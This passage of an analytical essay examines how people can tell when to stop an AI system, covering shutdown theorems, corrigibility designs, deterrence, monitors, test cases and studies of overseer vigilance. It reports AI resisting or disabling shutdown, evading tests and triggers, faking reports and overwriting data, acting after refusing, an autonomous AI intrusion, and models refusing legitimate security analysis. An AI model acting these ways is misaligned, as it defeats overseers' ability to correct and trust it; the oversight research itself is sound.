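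Suppose Rob's developer trained it to maximise commission. Booking at once earns 10, while asking Alice first earns 6 on average, because she would refuse 40% of the time. Making Rob less certain about her tastes doesn't give it a reason to ask, since its goal doesn't depend on them.

A small difference in goals can be harmless. Say Rob cares about Alice's benefit but also counts a bonus for every booking. When Rob is unsure of her tastes, the bookings she would refuse are worth −20 to her on average, so Rob still does better by asking if the bonus is below 20. Once Rob is 90% sure, those bookings are worth only −5 on average, and a bonus above 5 is enough to make Rob book without asking. A superior system will often be confident, perhaps rightly, which leaves less room for error in its goals.

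If the assistant in the File Deletion game only wants to run code, it never asks, and the person gets 1/2 on average. If it is forced to wait every time, she gets 1. Forced waiting therefore gains her 1/2 if the assistant is indifferent to her interests, but loses her 3/4 if it shares them. With these payoffs, she should require waiting only if she thinks the chance of indifference is above 60%. If the assistant could do something much worse than crash her computer, and she could recognise it when asked, a far smaller chance of indifference would justify the requirement.

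Proposition 4.3 is about an AI that uses its knowledge for the person's benefit, so it is no reason to give up a stop over an AI she doesn't trust. But distrust doesn't make her any better at using the stop. Forced waiting helped in the File Deletion game because she knew her version number. Someone who knows nothing relevant still has only the clerk's two fixed choices, to run the system every time or never.

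### Would such an AI accept the stop?

The AI must also be unable to evade forced waiting. In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) asks how to design an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, doesn't interfere with the button, and otherwise does its job well. He does not assume that the agent shares our goals, and he proves three theorems that suggest such an agent is hard to design.

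The first theorem assumes that the agent is broadly consistent in its choices and doesn't mind tampering with the button as such. We would be safe only if such an agent had no preference about whether the button is pressed, because if it prefers the button unpressed, it will try to prevent anyone from pressing it, and if it prefers it pressed, it will try to get someone to press it.

The second theorem suggests that useful agents will rarely be so neutral. For example, an agent that prefers to discover more facts might run for a short or a long time and find between zero and five facts in either case, which gives 36 ways to pair a short run with a long one. If its preferences are complete, meaning that it either ranks any two outcomes or counts them as exactly equal, it can be neutral about at most six of those pairs.

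The third theorem concerns patience. An agent that would rather find 101 facts tomorrow than 50 today would also give up today's 50 to prevent a shutdown that would stop it from finding tomorrow's 101. More patient agents will give up more to prevent a shutdown, but an agent without patience isn't very useful.

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, thinks that arguments that a dangerous AI would be hard to stop need more support. He describes how his dog drops something disgusting when he asks, although it would have preferred to eat it. Similarly, an AI could prefer to keep working until someone asks it to stop, and then prefer to stop. A catastrophe would also set back many goals, so an AI with one of those goals might have its own reason to accept a stop. Some models have resisted shutdown in tests, but Thorstad considers the evidence too limited to show what a system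 would do when its actions threatened a catastrophe.

Thornley considered training agents to dislike interfering with the shutdown button, but he doubts that anyone could confirm that the dislike was strong enough and covered every form of interference, from threats to decoy buttons. He and Thorstad disagree mainly about how much assurance we should demand. Thorstad worries that designs meant to provide that assurance have a high "safety tax", meaning they make the AI noticeably worse at its work.

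Neth's objection applies even to an AI with the right goal. If Alice errs 2% of the time, the confident Rob does slightly worse by obeying her than by booking without asking. He loses nothing by hearing her answer first and then booking anyway, so the theorem about free evidence supports an AI that listens to its overseer, but not necessarily one that obeys her. Whether it obeys depends on its starting beliefs about what people want. An AI with sensible beliefs may benefit Alice by ignoring her occasional mistaken refusals, but one with strange beliefs could carry out a climate plan that permanently turns the sky orange and dismiss our objections as mistakes. Neth points out that the off-switch game was meant to spare designers from specifying human preferences correctly, and that specifying the right starting beliefs is presumably just as hard.

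Several proposals are meant to make an AI accept a stop without relying on its uncertainty. In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (2025), Thornley proposes an agent with incomplete preferences, which would have preferences between runs of the same length but none between a shorter run and a longer one. He argues that it would then act as if it could not affect when it shuts down, even if it had a misguided goal such as making paperclips. So far, he and his co-authors have tested the training method only on simple agents.

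*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) instead makes obeying commands a goal in its own right, so that giving the person more information cannot weaken that goal. The paper also proves that accepting correction and doing good overall are logically independent. An AI could obey every stop command and still do more harm than good, and this could well happen if its overseer doesn't know when to stop it.

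*Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (Conitzer, 2026) discusses giving an AI the goal of being shut down. While the AI was too weak to do this itself, its best option would be to do the work we gave it. If it became capable enough, it would presumably switch itself off. The difficulty is making sure it does so harmlessly. Conitzer notes that it must not blow up the world to achieve its goal, or first create other powerful AIs to guarantee its shutdown.

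### The stop as a deterrent

These designs would help a stop work when someone uses it. But a stop can also be valuable without being used, if the prospect of it changes what a system or its provider does. In the clerk's model, the chance of a harmful run was fixed, but a stop that acts as a deterrent would lower it.

To illustrate with invented figures, suppose the benefits office pays a provider €1,000 a night to run the system. The provider could save €500 a night by skipping the check for recent changes in claimants' circumstances. The decisions would look just as convincing, so the clerk could not tell. But the office picks one night in a hundred at random, and the next day specialists re-examine every decision from that night. They always find out whether the system skipped the check, and if it did, the office stops using the system for good.

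Skipping the step tonight gains the provider €500 but carries a 1% chance of losing all its future income from the contract. Skipping is therefore profitable only if that income is worth less than €50,000. With a year left, an honest provider earns €365,000, while one that skips the step every night can expect about €146,000, because the office will probably catch it within a few months. In roughly the last six weeks, the threat of losing the contract no longer deters the provider, because it has too little income left to lose, unless it hopes for a renewal.

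The clerk doesn't have to judge any outputs for this to work, but the specialists do, and the deterrent depends on how well they judge them. Suppose they caught only 60% of the bad nights they checked and wrongly condemned 5% of the good ones. The provider's future income would then have to exceed about €91,000 to keep it honest. If they condemned good and bad nights equally often, honesty would not help the provider keep the contract, so it would have no reason to be honest. Deterrence therefore still needs someone who can judge outputs, but that person can work slowly, on a small sample, afterwards.

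The example assumes that the provider wants money, cares about next year's income and believes that the office will carry out its threat. The first two are probably true of most companies, though one close to bankruptcy may not care about next year. The provider may not believe the threat if the office has come to depend on the system.

The assumptions are much less secure for the AI system itself. It would need a goal that it could serve better by continuing to run, and it would have to weigh future runs against tonight's. It would also have to believe that the checks are real and be unable to predict them. An AI that could achieve its aim in one night would lose nothing by being stopped afterwards. Thornley's proposed agents would ignore the threat because they are neutral about when they shut down, and Conitzer's would welcome it.

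The threat works best on an AI that wants to keep running, but by Thornley's first theorem such an AI also has a reason to disable the stop. If it had the same stakes as the provider, with a year to go, disabling the stop and then skipping the step every night would be worth about €170,000 more to it than leaving the stop alone. The threat would then work only if the difficulty or risk of disabling the stop outweighed that gain. A provider might hide evidence from the specialists, but it cannot easily take away its customer's power to stop using the product.

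## What besides the outputs can tell an overseer to stop?

The specialists who kept the benefits provider honest could judge the decisions they re-examined. An overseer without such specialists needs a sign to stop that can be recognized without judging the outputs. The sign only has to be more common when the system is doing harm. If a bad run causes a loss of 50, the benefits clerk could use any sign that is twice as common on harmful nights, such as a jump in phone calls or an unfamiliar file on the server.

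### Harm and complaints

A claimant who loses her benefits knows things about her case that the clerk does not, such as whether she started a new job last month, so her complaint can give the office information it lacks. In a similar example from Gaube and colleagues, a hospital compliance officer responds to patient reports by ordering the retraining of an AI model, which does not require the officer to be able to read a scan.

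Every system produces some complaints, so the office needs a threshold. Suppose it normally gets ten a week, varying as they would if people complained independently (a Poisson distribution), and it suspends the system in any week that brings 20 or more. Chance alone will cause a suspension about once in five and a half years. Now suppose a fault makes the system wrongly cut off 40 people a week. If a quarter of them complain, the average rises to 20 complaints a week and the office has a 53% chance of suspending the system each week, so it will usually act within two weeks. If only one in twenty complains, the weekly chance is about 2%. The fault then lasts 47 weeks on average, and about 1,900 people lose their money.

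The manager who applies this rule only has to count. Someone else had to establish that ten a week was normal and that 20 was a sensible limit. A sudden rise may also have an innocent cause, such as a change in the benefit rules.

Complaints miss anyone who does not know that the system has wronged them. A rejected job applicant, for example, rarely learns that the software misread her CV. Complaints also miss errors in people's favour, since few claimants report being overpaid. Perez similarly finds that courts and agencies can stop a system once its harm is visible, especially if the harm is public. They are much less able to stop small harms before they add up, or catastrophes that unfold too fast for anyone to build a case.

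### Limits fixed in advance

A chemical plant's automatic trip is designed to shut the plant down before harm occurs. It starts the shutdown sequence when a measurement, such as the pressure in a vessel, exceeds a limit that engineers chose before the plant opened. The engineers worked out how much pressure the vessel can withstand and how long the shutdown takes, and set the limit low enough for the sequence to finish in time. Many plants use three sensors and trip when any two read too high, so one faulty sensor can neither cause a shutdown nor prevent one.

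Perez says the safest design is sometimes a machine that stops itself before calling a person. An automatic shutdown removes the step that went wrong at La Porte, where operators had to interpret an alarm, but it also means operators can't catch a false alarm before the machine stops.

Stock exchanges also use limits, and nobody has to know what the shares are worth to apply them. If the S&P 500 index falls 7% below the previous day's close, US exchanges normally halt all share trading for 15 minutes, as they did four times in March 2020.

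The EU has rules of this kind for firms that trade by algorithm. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) requires a firm to set limits before it deploys a trading algorithm, including on the price, value and number of its orders and on the positions it may build up. The firm's systems must block orders that are too large or too far from set prices. They must also count how often a strategy has run and disable the trading system after a preset number of repeats, until a designated member of staff switches it back on. Alerts about unexpected trading must appear within five seconds.

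Behind these limits is a manual stop, which the regulation calls "kill functionality". It lets the firm immediately cancel any or all orders that the market has not yet carried out, but completed trades stand. ESMA (2017), the EU's financial markets regulator, considers the function essential, particularly when an algorithm "is not behaving as expected", which a firm can notice without knowing what has gone wrong.

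The regulation requires compliance staff to have "at least a general understanding" of how the algorithms work. They must also have access to the kill function, or be in contact at all times with someone who does. To make up for their limited knowledge, the regulation requires them to be in continuous contact with colleagues who have detailed technical knowledge. Risk and compliance staff must also have enough authority to challenge the traders and enough skill to follow up an automatic alert. The overseer's limited understanding is tolerable because the firm has experts within reach and has already set numerical limits that define trouble.

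Trading venues need their own kill function. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* (2017) has them use it when, for example, the order book contains erroneous duplicate orders. A venue can recognise a duplicate without judging whether the original was a good trade.

Knight Capital had set limits, but according to the SEC its risk-monitoring tool was not linked to order entry, so passing a preset capital threshold did not stop the orders. Knight's unwanted positions grew by nearly $2.5 million a second on average, so an automatic stop at the account's $2 million limit would probably have halted the orders within seconds of the market opening. It might also have halted orders on ordinary days, so the firm would have had to choose a limit that did not interrupt normal trading too often.

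A limit on a total misses errors that leave the total unchanged. Suppose the benefits office halts any run that cuts off more than 3% of claimants, when 2% is normal. If a fault cuts off people who recently moved house but keeps paying an equal number who should have lost their benefits, the figure stays at 2%. Setting a limit also requires knowing the normal range. Engineers can calculate when a steel vessel will burst, but the first limits for a new AI system on a new task are partly guesses. This is presumably why the recitals to the trading rules call for cautious limits when a firm introduces an algorithm.

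### A stopping boundary in a clinical trial

Medical researchers regularly have to decide whether to halt a treatment before they know its effects. For many trials, they therefore set a stopping boundary in advance, which defines how bad the results must be at each of several checks to justify ending the trial.

Suppose researchers are giving a new drug to 30 patients, one group of ten after another. About 10% of patients with this illness would have a serious reaction on the usual treatment, and the researchers would accept the same rate for the new drug. They decide to stop the trial if serious reactions reach:

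- 4 among the first 10 patients;
- 6 among the first 20; or
- 8 among all 30.

If the drug is no worse than the usual treatment, the chance of four or more reactions in the first ten patients is 1.3%. The check at 20 patients adds a 0.7% chance of a false alarm and the check at 30 adds 0.3%, for a total of 2.3%. The same calculation for more dangerous drugs gives the chance that reactions will reach the boundary.

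| True rate of serious reactions | Chance that the boundary stops the trial |
|---|---|
| 10% (acceptable) | 2.3% |
| 15% | 12% |
| 30% | 77% |

The boundary is fairly good at stopping trials of a drug that triples the rate of reactions, but it fails to stop 88% of trials of a drug that raises the rate by half. Lowering the thresholds would catch more such drugs but also stop more trials of acceptable ones. Testing more patients would help, though it would expose more people to the drug.

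Researchers running a drug trial also have to fix the number of checks beforehand, because each check is another chance to mistake bad luck for a bad drug. If they compare two equally good treatments at five evenly spaced points, and stop whenever a difference at least as large as the one they see would occur by chance less than 5% of the time, they will stop about 14% of the trials. An overseer who checks a dashboard every hour and halts the AI system whenever a number looks odd has the same problem, usually without knowing it.

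A nurse can tell when a trial has reached four serious reactions, but doctors had to define a serious reaction and estimate the usual rate, and a statistician had to choose the thresholds. In real trials, experts often stay involved to the end. A committee independent of the researchers reviews the results and usually treats the threshold as strong advice, because it may know of something the count leaves out.

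A hospital could apply a similar boundary to a new AI system that decides which emergency patients to send home. Staff would count how many came back seriously ill within a week, without having to reassess the original scans. This would catch a system that sent home people with heart attacks. It would probably miss one that overlooked early cancers, since those patients might not return for a year.

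### Unusual behaviour

An overseer can also watch how a system works. If a purchasing agent opens the payroll files, something is wrong, whatever the quality of its orders. To know when to stop the agent on these grounds, the overseer needs only a list of the files, accounts and tools that the task requires, drawn up by someone who knows the job. But the list will not catch mistakes the agent makes within its permissions, such as ordering the wrong parts through the usual account.

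Harm can also come from a series of permitted steps. Dhodapkar and Pishori (2026), in *SafetyDrift*, describe an agent that has to summarise customer feedback and share it with a team. The agent reads the customer records, saves them in a working file and sends an email. Each step seems necessary for the task, but the email contains the customers' personal data.

Dhodapkar and Pishori's monitor tracks how sensitive the data an agent has read is, how powerful the tools it has used are, and whether its actions can be undone. It uses these to assign the agent one of five risk levels. It then looks up how often agents at that level, on that kind of task, went on to commit a violation within the next few steps, and intervenes if the chance is above a set threshold. Dhodapkar and Pishori collected 357 runs of Claude Sonnet on 40 simulated tasks and set aside 72 of the runs for testing. The monitor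 flagged 94.7% of the runs that ended in a violation, on average 3.7 steps beforehand, and 11.8% of the runs that did not. An AI model that judged each step separately flagged only 52.6% of the runs with a violation and 38.2% of those without one.

This result, which Perez cites as evidence that drift is detectable, does little to show that the monitor can tell a dangerous run from a harmless one on the same kind of task. Every run on a communication task ended in a violation, as did 80% of the runs on data handling, compared with 3% or 4% on debugging and system administration. A rule that ignored the agent's behaviour and stopped all communication and data-handling tasks, and no others, would have done about as well as the monitor, catching 97% of the violations across all 357 runs with a false-alarm rate of 12%.

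Its definition of a violation is also crude. The monitor can detect that an agent read sensitive data and then sent an email, but not whether the agent removed the data first. More than half of the test runs were violations, a far higher share than in normal use. If one run in a hundred were harmful, more than nine in ten of the monitor's alarms would be false, though the stops could still be worth making, as with the benefits clerk.

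*Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents* (2026) uses *safety drift* in another sense. In its tests, several models clearly refused malicious requests but later began to inspect or change the system anyway. The refusal was only text, and the program around the model let it go on planning. A deployer could have the program end the run whenever the model refuses a task. This would require no expertise from the overseer, but it would not stop a model that never refused.

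### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, unusual behaviour alerted Hugging Face to a break-in. According to the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), it used AI models to separate real warnings from the daily noise in its security records, and several of those warnings together revealed the intrusion.

The intruder had entered through a malicious dataset, which ran code on a machine that processed uploads. From there it collected passwords and digital keys and spread to several groups of internal servers over a weekend. Hugging Face closed that route, removed the intruder from the affected servers, rebuilt the compromised machines and replaced the stolen credentials. The company inferred from the attacker's many thousands of actions that it was an autonomous AI system, but did not know which model it was when it announced the incident on 16 July. OpenAI (2026), whose agents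 were responsible, later confirmed that Hugging Face had already stopped the activity on its servers by the time the two security teams made contact.

Hugging Face could stop the attack without knowing who was behind it or why, because it knew its own servers. Its staff had decided long before July what normal activity looked like, and had built software to watch for anything else. They also had the skill to shut the intruder out without taking down the whole service. The company came to understand the attack later, when it had AI agents analyse more than 17,000 recorded events. It first tried commercial models, which *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) identifies as Anthropic's. They refused much of the work because it resembled hacking, so the company switched to an openly available Chinese model.

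The stop also came late. Forlini dates the intrusion to 9–13 July, and by the end the attacker had reached some internal datasets. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches staff within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that the weekend had been a weak point.

Most overseers of AI systems would find the decision to stop harder than Hugging Face did. The company wanted nothing from the intruder, so it lost no useful work by shutting the intruder out. If an agent that the company used to maintain its servers had set off the same warnings, some of the odd activity might have been a clever repair.

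According to the security training company SANS, each of the intruder's first probes was also too faint to prompt staff to investigate. SANS recommends planting decoys, such as fake passwords and fake servers. Nobody has a legitimate reason to use a fake password, so a single attempt is strong evidence of trouble. An AI agent cannot easily tell a decoy from a real password or server. A security expert has to place the decoys convincingly, but anyone can respond when one sets off an alert.

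### Test cases with known answers

Airports check their baggage screeners by adding images of fake weapons to the scans of real bags. An overseer can test an AI system the same way, by mixing cases with known answers into its ordinary work and counting the mistakes.

If the system gets a share *r* of cases wrong, the chance that it gets *n* test cases all right is (1 − *r*)ⁿ. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one mistake, the overseer needs

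*n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *r*),

which is roughly 3/*r*. If the benefits office adds ten test cases to each night's batch, it has to wait as follows.

| Error rate | Test cases needed | Nights |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 6 |
| 1% | 299 | 30 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 300 |

Rare errors therefore take a long time to find, and the system keeps making them in the meantime. Running more test cases per night shortens the wait, but someone has to prepare each one.

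A single mistake is rarely enough reason to stop, because every system makes some. Suppose the office accepts an error rate of 1% but wants to stop the system if the rate has risen to 3%. Running 500 test cases at ten a night takes 50 nights, and the office could expect five mistakes from the acceptable system and 15 from the faulty one. If the office stops the system at ten or more mistakes, it catches the faulty system about 93% of the time and wrongly stops the acceptable one about 3% of the time.

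The expertise here comes from whoever supplies the answers. In the benefits office, experienced caseworkers could spend a day on each test case, which the clerk cannot do for a whole batch. If the system is better than the caseworkers, there may be no caseworker good enough to supply the answers. Sometimes the answers become known later. A bank, for example, knows which of its borrowers from five years ago repaid their loans. In a few fields, people can start with a solution and build the problem from it. Anyone with a computer can multiply two large prime numbers and ask a system to recover them from the product, although they could not do so themselves. This method generally does not work for benefit claims or medical diagnoses.

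Test cases reveal only the kinds of error they cover. If none of the office's 500 cases involves a self-employed claimant, the system could get every self-employed claimant wrong and still pass. The system must also be unable to distinguish the test cases from ordinary work. Volkswagen programmed its diesel cars to cheat in emissions tests, and the cars passed while polluting far more on the road. Perez adds that AI models often detect signs that they are being tested. A system that could identify the test cases might perform well only on those.

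### Disagreement between independent systems

The two angle-of-attack sensors on the Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX that crashed in 2019 disagreed by about 59 degrees, so even someone with no flight training could have told from the readings that at least one was wrong. An overseer can similarly compare two AI systems that do the same task and hold back any case on which they differ, without knowing which is right.

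Suppose two systems each get 5% of yes-or-no decisions wrong, and their errors are independent. The second system will disagree with 95% of the first one's errors and 5% of its correct decisions. Those are excellent hit and false-alarm rates for an overseer who cannot judge any of the outputs herself.

The figures depend heavily on the two systems making errors independently. If they share half their errors, perhaps because they learned from the same old decisions, the hit rate falls to 50%. The overseer would get no warning of this. Disagreements would drop from 9.5% of cases to 5%, which she could easily mistake for an improvement in the systems. So an expert has to choose systems that are likely to fail in different ways, which is difficult when a few companies supply the models behind most products.

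Disagreement is also less informative when one system is much better than the other. If the main system is wrong 1% of the time and the checking system 10%, they disagree on about 11% of cases, and the main system is right in 92% of those. Settling each dispute requires judging the outputs, which the overseer cannot do. She could instead monitor only the rate of disagreement and stop the main system if the rate rose well above 11%. That would detect a sudden decline in the main system, but not mistakes it had been making from the start.

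### Where the expertise goes

With all these triggers, the overseer only has to count something or respond to an alarm, because someone else has already exercised the expert judgement or will do so later. This helps an overseer who lacks time, since an engineer can spend months setting a limit that an operator has seconds to apply. It also helps one who lacks expertise, if her employer can hire people who have it. But when no human can judge the outputs, specialists can't write the test cases or settle the disagreements either. The remaining triggers are then mostly visible harm, limits on what the system may do, and problems constructed by starting from the answer.

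Using several triggers has limited benefit because their false alarms add up. If the office had five independent triggers, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm on a harmless run, and stopped whenever any one went off, it would stop about 23% of harmless runs. Hugging Face instead looked for weak signals that occurred together, which reduces false alarms but can miss a fault that sets off only one signal.

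Some faults would set off none of these triggers, because every trigger depends on somebody's idea of what is normal, and that idea can include the error. Suppose the benefits system learned from the decisions of staff who tended to disbelieve people with irregular earnings, and so it wrongly refuses a few dozen of them each month. Many of these people expect a refusal and do not complain. The total number of refusals is normal, because the office has always refused them, and the system opens only the files it should. The caseworkers who wrote the test cases share the old staff's view, and the checking system learned from the same records.

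Slow changes can escape notice for a similar reason. Offices often compare this month's figures with last month's, to allow for seasons and new rules. If wrongful refusals rise by 3% a month, no single month looks alarming, but after two years they have doubled. A fixed baseline would reveal the change, but it would also produce more false alarms, because the figures also change for other reasons.

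The system may also interfere with the evidence. Perez describes an experiment in which AI agents managing finances, under threat of dismissal, faked profit reports, overwrote the original data and denied it when questioned. A limit on reported losses would not have stopped them. The EU's trading rules sensibly require firms to check their own trading records against those of exchanges, brokers and other outsiders. A benefits office could do the same with bank records, as long as the system could not alter them.

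This protects the measurements, but a capable system could still learn which actions set off an alarm and avoid them. Perez points out that recorded incidents might therefore become rarer as systems become more capable, even if the risk hasn't fallen. If no alarm goes off for a year, the system may be safe or may have learned to avoid the triggers.

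## Do people who can stop a system do so in time?

Unless a trigger works automatically, a person has to notice it and act. Bainbridge (1983) argued in *Ironies of Automation* that this job may be impossible. She was writing about chemical plants and aircraft where computers had taken over routine control and left operators to watch for faults.

Her argument starts from the premise that a plant installs a computer because it does the job better than the operator. If engineers can fully specify the computer's decisions, it makes them faster than a person could and weighs more factors, so the operator cannot check in real time that it is following its rules. The operator can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable. But if the plant uses a computer because human judgement was not good enough for the task, the operator is relying on that same judgement. When the operator and the computer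 disagree, the operator has no good way to tell which is right.

This is a strong argument against relying on people to check individual decisions, but overseers may still be useful. A system that is better on average can make mistakes that a person would recognise, and an overseer who misses a bad decision may notice the damage afterwards.

Bainbridge gave other reasons why a person who can judge the machine may still fail to stop it. Citing experiments on vigilance, she wrote that even a highly motivated person cannot keep an effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. An alarm can detect problems instead, but then someone has to notice if the alarm breaks. Making operators keep a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without taking them in.

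Operators also lose skills they do not use. Someone who has watched a plant run itself for years may have to take over when it behaves strangely, which demands more skill than usual. She will also know little about the plant's current state. People who controlled plants by hand sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process, but an overseer who has to act at once has no time to do this. The computer can also compensate for a fault, so that the operator doesn't notice it until the computer can no longer compensate.

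Bainbridge therefore favoured automatic shutdown wherever stopping is simple and inexpensive. She would leave the decision to a person only if the process could safely run for several minutes while the operator worked out what was happening. She thought a plant should not be built if a failure would develop within seconds, no reliable automatic response was possible, and the consequences of failure were unacceptable.

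Overseers can also intervene too readily. Bainbridge knew of an automated plant where managers had to be present during the night shift because the operators would otherwise switch the plant to manual control. She connected this with the job, which was boring but carried a lot of responsibility.

### Watching a machine that rarely fails

Later experiments supported her point about attention. In a 1993 flight-simulator study, Raja Parasuraman and his colleagues gave people several tasks at once and had software handle one of them, watching the engine gauges. When the software's reliability stayed constant, people missed most of its failures. They caught far more when its reliability varied, or when watching the gauges was their only task. They could read the gauges, so their misses came from inattention rather than an inability to judge.

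Neglecting a reliable machine is partly sensible, since watching it takes attention away from other things. But neglect leads to automation bias, in which an overseer may follow bad advice from the machine or miss a problem because the machine gave no warning. Someone who only waits for warnings is exposed to the second error.

More warnings would not necessarily help, because people learn to ignore alarms that are often false. In experiments, many people respond to an alarm about as often as it is right, which is called probability matching. Suppose the benefits clerk, facing a loss of 50 from a harmful run, had an alarm that caught 60% of harmful runs at a 5% false-alarm rate, so that about 11% of its alarms were real. If she responded to only 11% of them, she would stop about 6% of harmful runs instead of 60%, and the alarm's average benefit would be 0.03 per run instead of 0.25. She should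 respond every time, because the 11% chance that an alarm is real is well above her break-even point of about 2%.

Automated driving is a harder test because the overseer has little time. Gaube and colleagues describe handover, in which a person takes control when the AI fails or reaches its limits, as the least demanding form of effective oversight. Handover still requires the person to know what is going on. In simulators, drivers typically need a few seconds to take over after a warning, and often longer if they have been doing something else. At 110 kilometres an hour, a car travels about 90 metres in three seconds.

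Sometimes the driver gets no useful warning. In March 2018 an Uber test car struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car's sensors had detected her more than five seconds before the impact, but the software failed to recognise her as a pedestrian. The safety driver's job was to brake if the software went wrong. US investigators found that the driver had been looking at her phone and looked up only about a second before the crash. They also criticised Uber for doing too little to guard against such inattention.

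This case was closer to Bainbridge's point about vigilance than to a person facing a superior system, since an attentive driver might well have recognised the danger. The driver's employer had asked her to watch a machine for long periods and had not checked that she was watching.

### Does it help to understand the work?

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, tested how well people catch an AI's mistakes with and without a visible sign of trouble. Each of their 36 participants knew at least basic Python and used an AI coding agent on six short tasks. In two tasks, the agent wrote correct code. In two others, its code failed an automatic check, and a comment pointed to the problem. In the remaining two, the code passed the check but broke a less obvious requirement or failed in an unusual case.

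Participants could read, test and edit the code, and they had the full requirements. The researchers had told them that the check covered only basic functions. Participants still resolved only 28 (39%) of the 71 silent faults for which the study had results.

Participants in the study readily noticed the visible failures, but they could not move on until the check passed. An overseer who can dismiss a warning and carry on might do worse.

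Skill made a considerable difference to the silent faults:

| Python skill, by the participants' own rating | Participants | Silent faults resolved |
|---|---|---|
| Beginner | 6 | 17% |
| Intermediate | 23 | 39% |
| Advanced | 7 | 57% |

The top and bottom groups were small, so the percentages are uncertain. Experience with AI agents had no detectable relation to success. An employer choosing an overseer should therefore probably care more about whether she understands the work than about how often she has used AI agents.

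Even the advanced programmers missed more than two-fifths of the silent faults. The tasks were short and the requirements were written down, so lack of ability probably doesn't explain all the misses. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the fault and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Part of that gap may be time spent fixing the faults they found. But participants also rated themselves as more thorough on the tasks where they caught the fault, which suggests that they missed some faults because they didn't look hard enough.

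Participants rarely realised that they had missed something. In 34 of the 43 failures, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. This matters for any rule that tells people to stop when they have doubts, because most of these participants apparently had few. Asking how thoroughly they had checked was more useful. Of the sixteen people who caught one silent fault and missed the other, ten rated their checking as more thorough on the one they caught, and only one rated it as less thorough.

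A visible failure seemed to make people more careful, but perhaps only briefly. Participants caught 12 of 24 silent faults that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correctly completed task came in between. Those 11 cases came from only six people, so they may exaggerate the drop. Still, the drop fits what Bainbridge wrote about vigilance, and if it is real, one good result can be enough for people to relax.

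Dissanayake and colleagues had earlier interviewed 12 regular users of AI, some of whom had deliberately reduced their checking. One said they looked closely at the system's work at first, then left it alone once it seemed to be doing a good job. Another knew they were not checking and called it a problem of discipline rather than awareness. A third started checking properly again only after an AI cited an article that didn't exist. Training people to recognise errors would do little for the second user, who already knew checking was necessary.

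Supervision can also work reasonably well when the overseer knows what to look for. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) studied people who supervised an AI agent as it used websites containing dark patterns, designs that steer users towards choices they might not otherwise make. In 14 of 16 tasks, participants were less likely to fall for the dark patterns when they supervised the agent. But they focused on the agent's chosen path and became less aware of the rest of the page. Thirteen said they had to guess why the agent acted as it did.

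None of these studies directly tests Bainbridge's hardest case. Researchers can count the errors an overseer misses only if they know which outputs are wrong, so most experiments use tasks that some human can judge. The beginners in the coding study come closest to overseers who cannot judge outputs, and they caught about one silent fault in six. Overseers of a system that outperforms every available expert would presumably do no better, unless its errors had visible effects.

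### How often people interrupt AI agents

Outside the laboratory, the best data come from programmers. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asks its user by default to approve each action before taking it. Users approve about 93% of these requests, according to Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion*. Without knowing which requests were harmful, nobody can tell whether users are rubber-stamping them or correctly approving the 93% or so that are fine and refusing the rest.

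Many users eventually turn approval requests off. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new users let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, rising to more than 40% after roughly 750 sessions. Over the same period, users also interrupt the agent in a larger share of turns, the stretches of work between two user messages. The share is 5% for new users and about 9% for experienced ones, according to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026).

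So experienced users seem to no longer approve each step and instead intervene when something looks wrong. This can be a sensible use of limited attention, but it works only if they notice the problem while the agent is working. They may also interrupt more often just because they give the agent harder tasks. Anthropic's analysis of 500,000 sessions found that as tasks became more complex, the number of times the agent stopped itself grew faster than the number of human interruptions. On harder tasks, a larger share of stops therefore depended on the agent recognising that it needed help.

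*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 coding-agent sessions from open-source programmers who had agreed to share their records. The programmers interrupted the agent in 4.5% of turns. They objected after it had finished in roughly 46% of turns, by correcting its work, rejecting it or reporting a failure. An AI model classified most of these objections, so the 46% figure is approximate.

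The users had little time to interrupt. In the Claude Code sessions, which made up most of the data, half of all turns lasted about 20 seconds or less, and 90% ended within 90 seconds. A programmer can usually undo a bad change afterwards, so objecting late does little harm. An agent that sends payments or deletes customer records could do a lot of damage in 20 seconds, so its overseer could not rely on objecting afterwards.

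Frequent objections also do not mean that people are catching the errors that matter. Baumann and colleagues scanned the finished code for possible security weaknesses. The scan found 0.47 new weaknesses per 1,000 lines when the agent had written more than 99% of the code, compared with 0.12 when people had written all of it. Yet users objected about as often in both cases. Code with a security hole can run normally, so this is another fault that gives the user no obvious reason to stop the agent.

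Users do notice when an agent goes beyond its instructions. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) surveyed developers and found that they stepped in mainly when an agent departed from the purpose, scope or direction of the task. They also wanted agents to pause at similar points. Among those who had stepped in because an agent changed more than they had asked for, 59% wanted it to check with them before departing from the original plan. A person can judge whether a system has gone beyond its instructions even if it is more capable than she is, because she knows what she asked for.

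*Large-Scale Study of GitHub Copilot Trajectories* (2026) examined pull requests, which are proposed changes to a shared program, from another coding agent and found that no human intervened in 58% of them. Some of those changes needed no correction, so the 58% should not all be counted as failures of oversight. Projects accepted changes more often when someone intervened, but this does not show that intervening improved the code, since people may put more effort into changes they already want.

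### When the need to stop is clear

The coding studies do not show whether people would act if they knew something was wrong. Two cases from outside AI suggest they often would not.

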